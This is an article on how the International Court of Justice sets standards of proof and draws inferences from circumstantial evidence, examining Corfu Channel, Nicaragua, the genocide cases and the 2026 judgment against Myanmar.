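# Standards of proof and circumstantial evidence at the International Court of Justice

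## How facts are proved before the Court

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, settles legal disputes between states. Many of these disputes are as much about what happened as about what the law requires, so the judges must decide how convinced they need to be before they treat an alleged fact as established. This level is called the standard of proof. No written rule sets it for the ICJ. The Court has set it case by case, from its first judgment on the merits of a dispute, *Corfu Channel* (1949), to its judgment of 19 November 2026 that Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. That was the first time the Court had held a state responsible for the crime, as Agence France-Presse reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The same problem of proof would arise if a future treaty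 banned some kind of AI development and one party accused another of pursuing it in secret.

### Who can sue, and for what

Only states can be parties to a case, not individuals, companies or rebel groups. All members of the United Nations are parties to the Court's founding treaty, the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945), but a state can be sued only if it has also consented to the Court's jurisdiction. It can consent by agreeing with its opponent to submit a particular dispute, by declaring in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction, or by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the Court. The Gambia relied on such a clause, Article IX of the Genocide Convention, to sue Myanmar. In its ruling on Myanmar's preliminary objections, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), the Court noted that both states were parties to the Convention and that neither had entered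 a reservation to Article IX.

The Court decides whether a state has broken its obligations, and it can order that state to stop, make amends or pay compensation. Criminal tribunals, by contrast, try individuals and can imprison them, sometimes over the same events, and the results can differ. A UN tribunal convicted several men of genocide for the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, while the ICJ found in 2007 that the evidence did not establish that Serbia was directly responsible for it. Bills (2025) argues in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University, that press reports were wrong to say the Court had "cleared" Serbia, because it had found only that Bosnia's evidence fell short of the required standard. Bosnia could not appeal because the ICJ is a court of first and last instance, as Tomka and Proulx (2015) stress in *The Evidentiary Practice of the World Court*.

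### Burden and standard

Suppose that state A accuses state B of sending soldiers across the border to burn down a customs post, and B denies it. The burden of proof determines who loses if the judges cannot make up their minds. Here it is A, because A made the allegation. The standard of proof determines how sure the judges must be before they accept what A alleges. If they think it about 70 per cent likely that B's soldiers lit the fire, A wins under a standard of "more likely than not" and loses under one that demands near certainty. (The percentage is only an illustration. Lawyers who speak of probability here mean the strength of a belief, not a calculated figure.)

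Whichever side alleges a fact must prove it. If B admits the raid but pleads self-defence, B has to prove the attack it was responding to. The Court has also relaxed this rule where applying it strictly would require the impossible. In *Diallo* (2010), Guinea complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had denied a Guinean citizen procedural guarantees he was due. The Court held that, as a general rule, an applicant cannot be expected to prove that something did not happen when the public authority concerned can usually produce documents showing that it did. But Tomka, a judge and former President of the Court, and Proulx also describe a case in which the Court refused to relax the rule further. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina wanted Uruguay to prove that a riverside mill was harmless, or at least to share the burden of proof. The Court left the burden on Argentina but said Uruguay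 should still help by providing evidence in its possession.

According to Wolfrum (2007) in *Taking and Assessing Evidence in International Adjudication*, this duty to help and the burden of proof apply at different stages of a case. Both parties must co-operate with the Court while they are producing evidence. The burden of proof applies only afterwards, if the judges have weighed all the evidence and still find a fact unproved.

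### The pressure to answer

The applicant bears the legal burden of proof throughout a case, but a respondent that stays silent can still lose. Adil Haque explained this in Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026), during the January 2026 hearings in The Gambia's case against Myanmar. The Court would have had to reject The Gambia's claims if The Gambia had produced nothing persuasive, but it would not have had to accept them even if Myanmar had produced nothing. Once an applicant's evidence looks strong enough to meet the standard of proof, however, the respondent runs a higher risk of losing unless it attacks that evidence, brings its own or offers another plausible explanation of the facts. Some scholars call this the "tactical burden", though it is not a legal duty.

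The Gambia listed "indicators" of an intent to destroy the Rohingya, including extreme brutality and sexual violence. Myanmar's lawyers objected that the list created a presumption of intent, which Myanmar then had to rebut. Haque thought the objection was misguided because the indicators were evidence from which the judges might infer intent, and Myanmar was free to explain why they should not.

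Not everyone uses the words this way. Wolfrum writes that prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that suffices unless the other side rebuts it, does shift the burden to the opponent. Farnelli (2022), in *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof*, finds that the Court works in two steps. It first asks whether the opponent has produced evidence against an alleged fact. If not, it tends to treat the fact as established, and it weighs the evidence item by item only if there is a real contest. Haque's vocabulary is more consistent with the Court's statement in *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015) that even a genocide case does not justify reversing the burden. In practice the two accounts differ little, because under both a respondent that leaves a case unanswered risks losing.

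### What the judges may do, and what they cannot

Neither the Statute nor the Rules of Court, which the judges adopt to govern procedure, contains a standard of proof. Farnelli concludes that national legal systems differ too much for the Court to borrow one as a general principle common to them. English judges apply a much stricter standard in criminal trials than in civil claims, while judges in France, Italy or Germany ask in both whether the evidence has convinced them. In Farnelli's view, the Court can choose a standard under its inherent power as a court.

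There are few limits on what a party may submit. Tomka and Proulx recall that Norway brought a model trawler, complete with nets, to a fisheries case against the United Kingdom. The judges are just as free in weighing evidence, and no rule ranks one type of document or testimony above another. They admit hearsay, which many national courts exclude, but give it little weight.

Six articles of the Statute contain the Court's main powers over evidence:

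- **Article 48** empowers the Court to make orders for the conduct of a case and all arrangements for taking evidence.
- **Article 49** allows it to call on the parties, even before the hearing, for documents or explanations, and requires it to take formal note of any refusal.
- **Article 50** allows it to entrust any person or body with an enquiry or an expert opinion.
- **Article 51** provides for questions to witnesses and experts at the hearing, on conditions that the Court lays down.
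- **Article 52** allows it to refuse late evidence unless the other side consents.
- **Article 53** covers a party that fails to appear or to defend itself: the Court may decide for the other side, but only after satisfying itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law.

None of these powers lets the Court force a state to hand anything over. Wolfrum points out that international courts generally cannot issue subpoenas or bring contempt proceedings, and depend on states to carry out their orders. If a government refuses to produce documents, the Court can record the refusal and, in some circumstances, draw a conclusion from it.

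The Court relies largely on the evidence the parties bring. For the January 2026 hearings, The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert, and Myanmar called one witness, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the case page of the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar. In the resulting judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the Court appears to have put more work into weighing the evidence than into setting out the burden or standard of proof. Of the 646 paragraphs, 49 deal with the weight of the various kinds of evidence, one with the burden of proof and one with the standard of proof.

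### Direct and circumstantial evidence

Direct evidence shows the disputed fact itself. In the example of the customs post, it would be testimony from a guard who watched B's soldiers light the fire, or a written order to light it. Circumstantial evidence establishes other facts, from which the judges infer the disputed one. In the same example, those facts might be that B's army had closed the road that morning, that the fuel came from a military depot, and that no one else was in the area. One such fact proves little, since it may have an innocent explanation, but several that fit together can leave hardly any alternative.

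The Statute has no special rule about inference from circumstantial evidence. Wolfrum calls it an established tool, in which judges use general experience to infer facts that have not been directly proved from facts they have found. The conclusion must still meet the standard of proof. The stricter the standard, the fewer rival explanations the evidence can leave open, and this has caused most of the difficulty in the Court's gravest cases.

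### The Court's vocabulary

National lawyers commonly speak of three standards for proving a contested fact, but the Court rarely uses the names of these standards. It usually writes that evidence is or is not "sufficient", "convincing", "conclusive" or, in the genocide cases, "fully conclusive". The table pairs the two sets of terms, but the matches are approximate, and the Court has never published a scale of its own.

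| Common standard | What it requires | Nearest phrases in the Court's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities, or preponderance of the evidence | The fact is more likely than not | "Balance of evidence" (*Oil Platforms*, 2003); often "sufficient", though the word fixes no level by itself |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The fact is highly probable | "Convincing" (*Armed Activities*, 2005; *Ukraine v. Russia*, 2024) |
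| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains; probability comes close to certainty | "Fully conclusive" (*Bosnia v. Serbia*, 2007; *Croatia v. Serbia*, 2015); "conclusive" in *Corfu Channel* (1949), though its level in *Oil Platforms* is less clear |

To see how often the Court commits itself to any of this, Bills reviewed all 147 contentious cases (disputes between states, not requests for advisory opinions) on the Court's website up to 25 June 2025. Of these, 75 had ended in what the survey counts as judgments on the merits. The categories below overlap.

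| What the judgment contains | Judgments, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| A heading on the standard of proof | 3 |
| An explicit standard | 4 |
| A reason for using a particular standard | 5 |
| Only general or implicit wording, such as "sufficient" | 41 |
| No discernible reference to any standard | 31 |

The four judgments that state the standard of proof explicitly are the two genocide judgments of 2007 and 2015, *Ukraine v. Russia*, and *Somalia v. Kenya* (2021), a maritime boundary dispute in which the Court asked for "compelling" evidence that a state had tacitly agreed to a boundary. In the other 71 judgments, readers have to infer the standard.

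The count of 31 probably overstates how often the Court is silent. Seven of those decisions are on requests to interpret or revise an earlier judgment, which often involve little new evidence. One reader also decided how to divide cases between the last two categories. The *Arrest Warrant* judgment of 2002, for example, is among the 31 even though the survey's notes record the word "sufficient" in it. Moving a few cases between the categories would not change the main result that the Court hardly ever names its standard.

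With so little guidance, scholars disagree about whether the Court's phrases stand for different standards. Farnelli takes them to be different wordings of the familiar standards. On this reading, "sufficient" means only that the evidence reached whatever level of proof the case required. Bills sees a differentiated system in which the Court requires "conclusive" and "fully conclusive" evidence for grave charges and applies a more flexible standard of "sufficient" evidence elsewhere, for instance in boundary disputes. Both cite nearly the same pages of Chester Brown's 2007 book, *A Common Law of International Adjudication*, Farnelli for the view that the phrases are variants and Bills for the view that "sufficient" evidence is a distinct standard.

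Scholars also disagree about the default standard. Tomka and Proulx say the usual standard is close to a preponderance of the evidence. Wolfrum agrees, but makes exceptions for grave charges and for the Court's own jurisdiction. Bills finds no identifiable default.

The judgments partly support each side. In *Armed Activities*, where the Congo accused Uganda of invasion, looting and abuses against civilians, the Court described the evidence within a few paragraphs as "convincing", "persuasive", "credible" and "sufficient". It is hard to believe that the judges were changing standards each time, so Farnelli seems to have the stronger argument about the middle of the range. The wording is more deliberate at the top. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence that a state had committed genocide, but in the next paragraph it used a different formula for a failure to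 prevent or punish genocide. Both studies predate the judgment against Myanmar, in which the Court kept to the same language. According to a guide to the judgment, *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the Court was "fully convinced" of the intent to destroy and rejected one of The Gambia's four categories of genocidal act because conclusive proof was lacking.

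## Inferring what a state knew: Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 four British warships left the Greek port of Corfu and sailed north through the strait between the island and Albania. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Albanian bay of Saranda. A second destroyer, *Volage*, took it in tow and struck another mine. The explosions killed 44 British officers and men and injured 42. Both ships were in Albanian territorial waters, in a channel that the British navy had swept for mines in 1944 and checked again in early 1945.

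Relations between the two countries were already tense. In May an Albanian coastal battery had fired on two British cruisers in the strait, and Albania insisted that foreign ships needed its permission to pass. Britain denied this and sent the October squadron partly to see whether Albania would fire again. (The Court later held, by fourteen votes to two, that this passage was lawful, although Britain had refused to produce some of its naval orders.)

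Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers returned without Albania's consent and cut 22 mines from their moorings at the same spot. In 1948 the two governments agreed to ask the International Court of Justice whether Albania was responsible for the explosions and whether Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the Court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because it inferred that Albania had known of the minefield and had warned nobody.

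### Linking the explosions to the minefield

The Court first had to connect the explosions with the mines that Britain found in November. Albania suggested that the ships might have hit stray mines from wartime minefields, and that the minefield found in November had been laid after 22 October. The Court appointed three naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands as experts. They concluded from the damage that both ships had struck moored contact mines, which float at the end of an anchored cable and explode when a ship touches them. The mines Britain had found were also moored contact mines, of the German GY type.

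The experts could say that the minefield was recent but not whether it was older than the explosions, because a few days in the water would make no visible difference. The Court therefore considered whether Albania's version was plausible. It required two other mines of the same kind to have been lying close together in a channel that the British had already swept, and a whole minefield to have appeared there within the next three weeks. The Court called this "too improbable to be accepted". *Dissenting opinion by Judge Azevedo* (1949) disagrees with other parts of the judgment but reaches the same result here by elimination, citing John Stuart Mill's rules for isolating a cause.

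### The claim against the Yugoslav ships

Britain's gravest allegation was that Albania had taken part in the minelaying. Britain never formally dropped the charge that Albania itself had laid the mines, but it offered no evidence for this, and Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. Britain mainly argued that two Yugoslav warships, the *Mljet* and the *Meljine*, had laid the mines shortly before 22 October with Albania's connivance.

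The main witness was Karel Kovacic, a former lieutenant-commander in the Yugoslav navy. He testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the two ships in the port of Sibenik, and that the ships had left around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. The Court sent two of its experts to Sibenik to test his account. They retraced his movements at comparable times of day, using a Yugoslav ship of the same class. From a launch passing the cove, they could see the ship and people on its deck, so he could have seen mines being loaded. But the cove was in shadow by then, and he could not have made out fresh paint on the mines or the horns that trigger them. At the later hour when he claimed to have watched the ships from a terrace, the terrain would have hidden them completely.

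Krylov thought that the visit had deprived the testimony of any value (*Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, 1949). The Court declined to decide whether Kovacic was telling the truth, because his evidence was insufficient even if he was. Evidence that mines were loaded at Sibenik did not prove that they were laid off Saranda. To show that, Kovacic relied on a Yugoslav officer whom he would not name and who had heard it from another officer. Krylov called this "hearsay in the second degree". The Court treated it as mere allegation and held that such an exceptionally grave charge needed "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

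Britain also offered circumstantial evidence of the plot, saying that Yugoslavia was the only state in the area with GY mines and that it had signed a treaty of friendship and mutual assistance with Albania in July 1946. The Court found no proof that Yugoslavia had any GY mines. The treaty did exist, but an alliance does not prove that two states committed a crime together.

### What control of territory proves

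Britain's remaining argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The Court refused to presume that a state knows what happens in waters it controls. It held that control by itself "neither involves prima facie responsibility nor shifts the burden of proof", so the state that alleges knowledge still has to prove it. But a state may have to give an explanation when someone commits an unlawful act on its territory, and it cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. It may even have to describe what it did to find out.

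Albania's control of its territory affected how Britain could prove that Albania knew about the mines. Britain could not freely station observers on the Albanian coast or question the soldiers there, so it had little prospect of direct proof. The Court held that a state in that position should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Such evidence has special weight when several connected facts point "logically to a single conclusion", but the inferences must "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

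The word "liberal" refers to the kinds of evidence the victim may use, not to a lower standard of proof. A state with no eyewitness or incriminating document can rely entirely on circumstantial evidence, but that evidence must still exclude every reasonable alternative. This is the language of a criminal trial, and the Court later set a similarly strict test for inferring genocidal intent.

Britain proved knowledge but not collusion, probably because the evidence on the two points differed. The evidence of knowledge concerned ships working for hours close to a guarded shore, whereas the treaty was just as consistent with an innocent Albania as with a guilty one. The Court's remark about exceptional gravity might suggest that collusion had to meet a higher standard, but a standard could hardly be higher than "no room for reasonable doubt".

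### Albania's watch and its silence

Part of that evidence was Albania's own behaviour. It had kept a close watch on the strait since at least May 1946. The commander who fired on the British cruisers was acting under a "General Order". Albania demanded in diplomatic notes that ships ask permission, and its delegate to the UN Security Council spoke of the country's vigilance. Captain Ali Shtino, acting commander of the coastal defences in the fortnight before the explosions, testified that look-outs had to report every movement in the channel. Both sides now accepted that the minefield was new, so someone must have laid it during this watch. The Court concluded that Albania's claim of ignorance was "somewhat improbable", which fell well short of finding that Albania knew.

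Albania's behaviour afterwards made its claim of ignorance look less credible. On 13 and 27 November it sent telegrams to the UN Secretary-General protesting against the British minesweeping. The first did not mention the minefield, and the second did not complain about whoever had laid it, although laying mines there without Albania's consent would have been a very serious violation of its sovereignty. Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania opened no inquiry and did not notify shipping of the mines after their discovery. The Court thought this conduct would make sense if Albania had known of the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

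### What the look-outs could see

The other part of the evidence concerned the view from the coast. The mines lay in two methodical rows, the nearest about 500 metres from the shore. The experts estimated that the ships would have spent two to two and a half hours in the area under watch. In their first report, of 8 January 1949, they wrote that a look-out with ordinary binoculars could easily have observed the operation from the nearest stretch of coast, but that they did not have enough information to say whether anyone could have heard it. The Court did not find the report entirely conclusive and sent two of the experts to Saranda.

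The two experts ran their main test on the night of 28 January. One went up to St George's Monastery, where Albania kept a look-out post, with experts for both governments. The other sailed a motor ship along the line of the eastern row of mines. The ship was hard to see because there was no moon, it showed no lights, and it was only 27 metres long and very low in the water. The party at the monastery heard the engine at 1,800 metres and first saw the ship at about 670 metres. After the ship turned away, they could follow it to about 1,900 metres. Albanian officials had said that the soldiers at the monastery slept at night, but two soldiers with rifles stopped the party on its way up.

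The experts considered it "indisputable" that coastguards must have noticed the minelaying if the weather was normal and look-outs with binoculars kept a normal watch at Cape Kiephali, the monastery and Denta Point. Albania acknowledged having posts at the first two. At Denta Point the experts found trenches, machine-gun positions and a newspaper from September 1948, and inferred that guards had been there until then. The Court still held that no one had proved the existence of a look-out post there.

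Without a lookout at Denta Point, what could be seen from the other posts depended on the route the minelayers took. When the judges asked further questions, the experts described what would have been visible from each post if the ships had left the way they came.

| Route of the ships | Direction in which they laid the mines | Cape Kiephali | St George's Monastery | Denta Point (post not proved) |
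|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the north and back | Southwards | Would see them | Might not see them | Must have seen them |
| From the north and back | Northwards | Would see them | Would see them | Must have seen them |
| From the south and back | Southwards | Would not see them | Might not see them | Must have seen them |
| From the south and back | Northwards | Would not see them | Must have seen them | Must have seen them |

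The third row is a problem for the judgment because lookouts at both of the posts that Albania acknowledged could have missed ships that came from the south and laid the mines southwards. The Court relied on the experts' findings for ships from the north, although it had found that the minelayers were unknown and so had no basis for assuming where they came from. It printed the later answers in an annex without discussing them. The scenario in the third row is also plausible. The experts thought that ships returning north would most sensibly lay the mines northwards, to avoid crossing their own minefield, and by the same reasoning ships returning south would lay them southwards.

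### Why the inference needed both kinds of evidence

Albania's behaviour alone could not have proved Britain's case. Britain had to prove that Albania knew of the minefield before the ships reached it, when a warning could still have saved them. Albania's silence in November would also fit a government that learned of the minefield only after the explosions, or that suspected an ally and preferred not to ask. The evidence that Albania kept a close watch did concern the period before the explosions, but it did not show that a look-out could detect a darkened ship at night.

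The tests showed that minelaying could be seen from the shore even in poor light. On their own, they would have proved only what an attentive soldier could see. Albania's orders and gunfire were the evidence that its soldiers were attentive. Its later silence also made it less likely that news of the minelaying had stopped at a look-out post before reaching the government.

Albania was responsible only if it knew of the mines early enough to warn the British ships. Its counsel accepted that a state which knew in time would be responsible, and the Court based the duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity". The Court did not have to determine when the mines were laid, because Albania would have had time to give a warning even if they had been laid the night before. The look-out at the monastery reported the ships at about 13.00, and *Saumarez* struck a mine at about 14.53.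 Albania had almost two hours to warn them and did nothing. In December 1949 the Court ordered it to pay Britain £843,947.

### The dissents

Several judges thought the evidence left considerable room for doubt. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha* (1949) contains the most searching criticism of the Court's logic. Britain had used largely the same facts to argue both that Albania plotted with Yugoslavia and that Albania knew of the mines. Badawi Pasha asked how facts that were mere conjecture as proof of a plot could be certain proof of knowledge.

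The objection is right that knowledge cannot be inferred from an unproven plot. But knowledge is a weaker claim than complicity. Albania would have known of the mines whether it plotted with Yugoslavia, plotted with someone else, or merely saw the ships laying them and kept quiet, so evidence can rule out ignorance without showing which of these happened. Badawi Pasha accepted that knowledge could be considered separately, but he required what amounted to physical proof that the local authorities had seen the minelaying. The objection therefore weakens the evidence of Albania's conduct, which suggested complicity as much as knowledge, more than it weakens the visibility tests.

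Krylov and Badawi Pasha criticised the tests. Krylov noted that the observers at the monastery were expecting the ship and knew when it had left port, that the night was calm and clear, and that the nearest mine was 2,000 metres from the monastery, much farther than the distance at which they first saw the ship. Badawi Pasha added that the mines could have been laid on any day since 15 May, so nobody knew what the weather had been. On this view, the experts had established only what would have happened if several unproved conditions were true. Judge Zoričić, in a declaration attached to the judgment, argued that soldiers at the two acknowledged posts could at most have seen ships passing, and that there was no evidence that they should have realised what the ships were doing.

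The experts had partly answered that last point. They told Zoričić that the minelaying ships would have drawn the look-outs' attention, and Shtino's orders required reports of every movement. The objection about the weather is harder to answer, because the tests showed that darkness alone would not have hidden the ships but did not rule out that rain or fog would have.

The dissenters also found innocent explanations for Albania's conduct. Krylov and Zoričić pointed out that its government was new and had no experience of international affairs. Badawi Pasha observed that innocent people accused of a crime may act awkwardly or protest too much. A state's behaviour is even harder to interpret, since it may result from compromise within the government or advice from abroad.

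*Dissenting opinion by Judge ad hoc Ečer* (1949) examined Albania's conduct in the most detail. Albania had chosen Ečer, a Czechoslovak law professor, because no Albanian sat on the Court. According to Ečer, Shtino's orders were meant to prevent another shooting like the one in May, and Albania had agreed in principle to a minesweep and proposed a joint commission to decide the area. He also argued that Albania first learned of the minefield from a British note of 9 December. If so, its silence in November means very little. The Court wrote that Albania was "fully aware" of the discovery when it sent its telegrams, but cited no document to show this.

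There was less disagreement about the standard of proof. Britain had argued that a conclusion beyond reasonable doubt was enough, even if another could not be absolutely excluded. Albania wanted the conclusion to be the only possible one. Ečer required it to be the only *rational* one, with any remaining doubt resolved in favour of the accused state, which is close to what the majority required. He started from the presumption that states obey international law, which was a conventional position. Cheng, in *General Principles of Law as applied by International Courts and Tribunals*, cites Ečer's opinion among the authorities for the rule that a state's responsibility must be proved and not presumed. Krylov asked for more, writing that a state could not be condemned "on the basis of probabilities" and that responsibility required "clear and indisputable" facts. Taken literally, this would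 make circumstantial evidence almost useless, because an inference nearly always leaves some possibility of error.

Azevedo, by contrast, favoured a presumption of fault. The victim would have to prove the damage and its cause, and the defendant would then have to show that someone else was to blame or that events were beyond its control. This would have greatly eased Britain's problem of access to evidence, but the majority had expressly refused to shift the burden.

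### Operation Retail and unlawfully gathered evidence

Much of the evidence against Albania came from an illegal operation. After the explosions, Britain announced that it would sweep the strait. Albania refused to allow this in its territorial waters, and the international mine-clearance board in London approved a sweep only on the condition that Albania consented. Albania then proposed a joint commission to define the area. Britain went ahead on 12 and 13 November, in what the parties called Operation Retail. An aircraft carrier and cruisers covered the minesweepers, and a French naval officer observed the second day.

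Britain admitted that international law did not normally allow such an operation. Its main defence was that it had to secure the mines before the minelayers or the Albanian authorities removed them. It first claimed a special right to intervene in another state's territory to collect evidence for an international tribunal. The Court rejected this right as a "manifestation of a policy of force", reasoning that only the most powerful states could use it and that it might corrupt the justice it was supposed to serve. The Court also rejected Britain's second argument, that the sweep was a form of self-help. It accepted Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance, but held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty.

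The International Court of Justice nevertheless used the mines Britain had found, two of which went to Malta for examination. It drew on their type, condition and position throughout its reasoning. The type matched the damage to the ships. The condition showed that the mines had been laid recently, while Albania was keeping a close watch. The experts used the positions to work out how long the minelayers had stayed and how near they had come to the shore. Without Operation Retail, Britain would have had two damaged ships, some mine fragments and very little evidence that Albania knew about the minefield.

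The Court gave no reason for using this evidence and did not consider whether to exclude the mines. By the end of the hearings, Albania no longer disputed that the minefield was new. The case therefore shows the Court using unlawfully gathered evidence, but it is not a reasoned ruling that such evidence is admissible. The result fits the Court's generally open approach to what parties may submit.

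The penalty for Britain was also mild. Albania had not asked for money, and the Court held that declaring the violation was sufficient satisfaction. Britain received a formal finding against it, but the evidence it had seized helped it win compensation. A state that expects the same treatment has little reason to stay out of its opponent's territory, despite what the Court wrote about the abuses of intervention.

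## How the Court ranks its sources: Nicaragua and Armed Activities

In *Corfu Channel* the Court could send its own experts to inspect the coast. More often it has to rely on what the parties file, such as newspaper cuttings, speeches, sworn statements and reports by other bodies. The judges have developed a practice for weighing these sources, much of it from two cases about the use of force, *Nicaragua* and *Armed Activities*.

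In July 1979 the Sandinistas, a left-wing revolutionary movement, overthrew the Somoza government in Nicaragua. From 1981 the United States financed the contras, rebels who fought the new government. Nicaragua sued in April 1984. The United States replied that it was acting in collective self-defence, helping El Salvador to resist an armed attack, because Nicaragua was arming rebels there. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the Court said the facts were hard to establish because the parties disagreed about whether some events had happened, the United States had stopped taking part in the case, and both sides had acted in secret. The Court considered ordering an enquiry but thought it impractical, since investigators might have had to visit several countries, including the United States.

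### Newspapers and public knowledge

The Court held that press articles and extracts from books cannot prove a fact, however objective they seem, but can help to corroborate it. Consistent press coverage can, however, show that a fact is public knowledge, and the Court may give this some weight. It had done so in 1980 in a case about American hostages in Tehran, where the reports agreed on the main facts. The Court also warned that widespread reports may all derive from one source, in which case they carry no more weight than that source.

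Public knowledge works best as proof when nobody tried to hide the event. Nicaragua offered only newspaper reports to prove that the United States and Honduras had held military manoeuvres near its border, and the Court accepted them because the manoeuvres were no secret. Public knowledge was weaker evidence of who caused the sonic booms that shook Nicaraguan cities in November 1984, because everyone there could hear the booms but the public had no independent way of knowing whose plane had caused them. Nicaraguan defence officials, quoted in American newspapers, blamed an American SR-71 reconnaissance plane. The Court called the incidents public knowledge "to some extent", noted that it knew of no specific American denial, and attributed the flights to the United States.

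### What officials say about their own state

The Court gives particular weight to senior officials' statements that damage their own state, because officials have little reason to invent them. It still considers how each statement reached it, giving more weight to a text in an official publication than to a newspaper quotation and taking extra care with translations. El Salvador alleged that Nicaragua's foreign minister had admitted supporting the Salvadoran rebels at a diplomatic meeting in July 1983. The Court did not treat the alleged admission as conclusive because it had neither his exact words nor confirmation from anyone else who was there.

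The Court can treat even a refusal to answer as an admission. Nine days after an attack on oil tanks in the Nicaraguan port of Corinto, a journalist asked President Reagan whether the CIA should be involved in such raids. Reagan defended covert action in general and declined to comment on specific operations. The Court took this as an admission that the United States had some role in the raid, but it did not infer that Americans had carried it out themselves.

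The Court was much more sceptical of officials who defended their own government. Two Nicaraguan ministers testified in person, and the foreign minister, Miguel d'Escoto, made a written declaration. The American Secretary of State, George Shultz, swore an affidavit that contradicted them. The Court reasoned that a minister whose country is litigating over an armed conflict will probably identify with its interests. It therefore kept the parts of this evidence that hurt the minister's own side or that nobody disputed, and treated the rest "with great reserve".

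The Court also distinguished between what witnesses had seen and what they believed. A witness's opinion that something had probably happened was not evidence of it, and hearsay carried little weight, as it had in *Corfu Channel*.

### Who mined the ports

In February and March 1984, mines damaged ships, including a Dutch dredger and a Soviet tanker, in three Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua counted twelve vessels damaged or destroyed and two people killed. Nicaragua never recovered an unexploded mine, whereas Britain had been able to show the Court the mines from the Corfu strait.

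The 1986 judgment describes several possible culprits for the mining of the ports. A shipping newspaper reported that one contra group, ARDE, had claimed responsibility. Another, the FDN, had also claimed to have laid the mines, but its former leader Edgar Chamorro swore that a CIA official had told him to issue the claim and that the FDN had played no part. Reagan said on television that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the mines.

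The best evidence came from the United States Senate. The Director of the CIA had told its intelligence committee that President Reagan had approved a CIA plan to mine the ports, and senators heard this on 10 April 1984. The Senate voted the same day that no funds should go to such mining. This was a second-hand account of what the Director had said, but it was on the public record, came from people in a position to know, and hurt their own government.

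The Court found that the US President had authorised a government agency to lay mines, and that people paid by the agency had laid them under the supervision of US agents. Press reports dated the authorisation to December 1983 and a committee member dated it to February 1984, so the Court placed it in "late 1983 or early 1984".

The Senate record showed a plan, but not who had carried it out. For that, the Court had little besides press reports quoting unnamed American administration officials, who said that Latin American agents of the CIA had laid the mines from speedboats. Under the Court's own rule, such reports could only corroborate other evidence. The finding is still convincing, because mines appeared in the ports after the President had approved a plan to put them there. Even Stephen Schwebel of the United States, the judge who most strongly opposed the judgment, later wrote that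 his country had acknowledged the mining.

The Court applied its rule more loosely to a series of attacks on ports and oil installations. Besides press reports, it had statements by Chamorro and a Nicaraguan minister, and a supposed CIA memorandum that the *Wall Street Journal* had excerpted and the American government had not denied. By the Court's own account, none of these mentioned the explosion at the Puerto Sandino oil pipeline on 14 October 1983. The Court still attributed the explosion to the United States, perhaps because the same pipeline had been attacked in a similar way a month earlier.

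### Who armed the Salvadoran rebels

The American claim of self-defence depended on whether Nicaragua's government was sending arms to El Salvador. Much of the evidence came from Nicaragua's side. Its witness David MacMichael, a former CIA analyst, testified that American intelligence had detected no such traffic while he worked at the CIA, from March 1981 to April 1983. But when Judge Schwebel questioned him, he agreed that the Nicaraguan government had been involved in the traffic in late 1980 and early 1981.

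At the Court's request, Nicaragua also produced its record of an August 1981 meeting between its leader, Daniel Ortega, and an American diplomat, Thomas Enders. Enders said that Nicaragua had halted the flow of arms in March, and Ortega did not contradict him. Ortega had also reportedly said that Nicaragua stopped the use of an airstrip for such activities at around that time. The Court saw how quickly the authorities had acted as a strong sign that someone had been using the airstrip to send arms.

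The Court concluded that arms had passed through Nicaragua intermittently between July 1979 and early 1981. It found insufficient evidence that significant traffic continued after that, or that the government was responsible in either period.

For the later period, the Court relied mainly on the lack of evidence from American surveillance. It reasoned that the United States would probably have detected heavy and persistent traffic, and that traffic light enough to escape the Americans could also have escaped Nicaragua, which had far fewer resources. El Salvador and Honduras had failed to stop the traffic too. The Court also cited *Corfu Channel* for the rule that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge of what happens there.

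This reasoning is weaker for the earlier period. A government that could promptly close the airstrip presumably knew what it was for, though it might have found out only when the United States complained. MacMichael's concession was also evidence against the government. The Court did not accept his opinion as proof, but he had read the intelligence himself, and his concession hurt the side that had called him.

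In May 1983 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives reported that its evidence showed "with certainty" that arms were crossing Nicaragua with the Sandinistas' help. The committee had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since in the same month it approved a proposal to end American support for military operations in Nicaragua. The Court quoted the report but did not explain why it found MacMichael's account more persuasive. It may have mattered that the judges could question MacMichael but could not see the committee's intelligence.

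### Schwebel's dissent

In his dissenting opinion, Judge Schwebel (1986) called Nicaragua's denials "demonstrably false". He argued that the supply of arms paused in the spring of 1981 but resumed in 1982, and that supplying them was legally equivalent to an armed attack on El Salvador.

He thought that the Court's rules of evidence looked fair but favoured secretive governments, because a rule that gives weight to admissions helps whoever is suing the more open state. Anyone could find damaging admissions in the records of Congress or in American newspapers, whereas the Sandinistas censored the press and published little that could be used against them.

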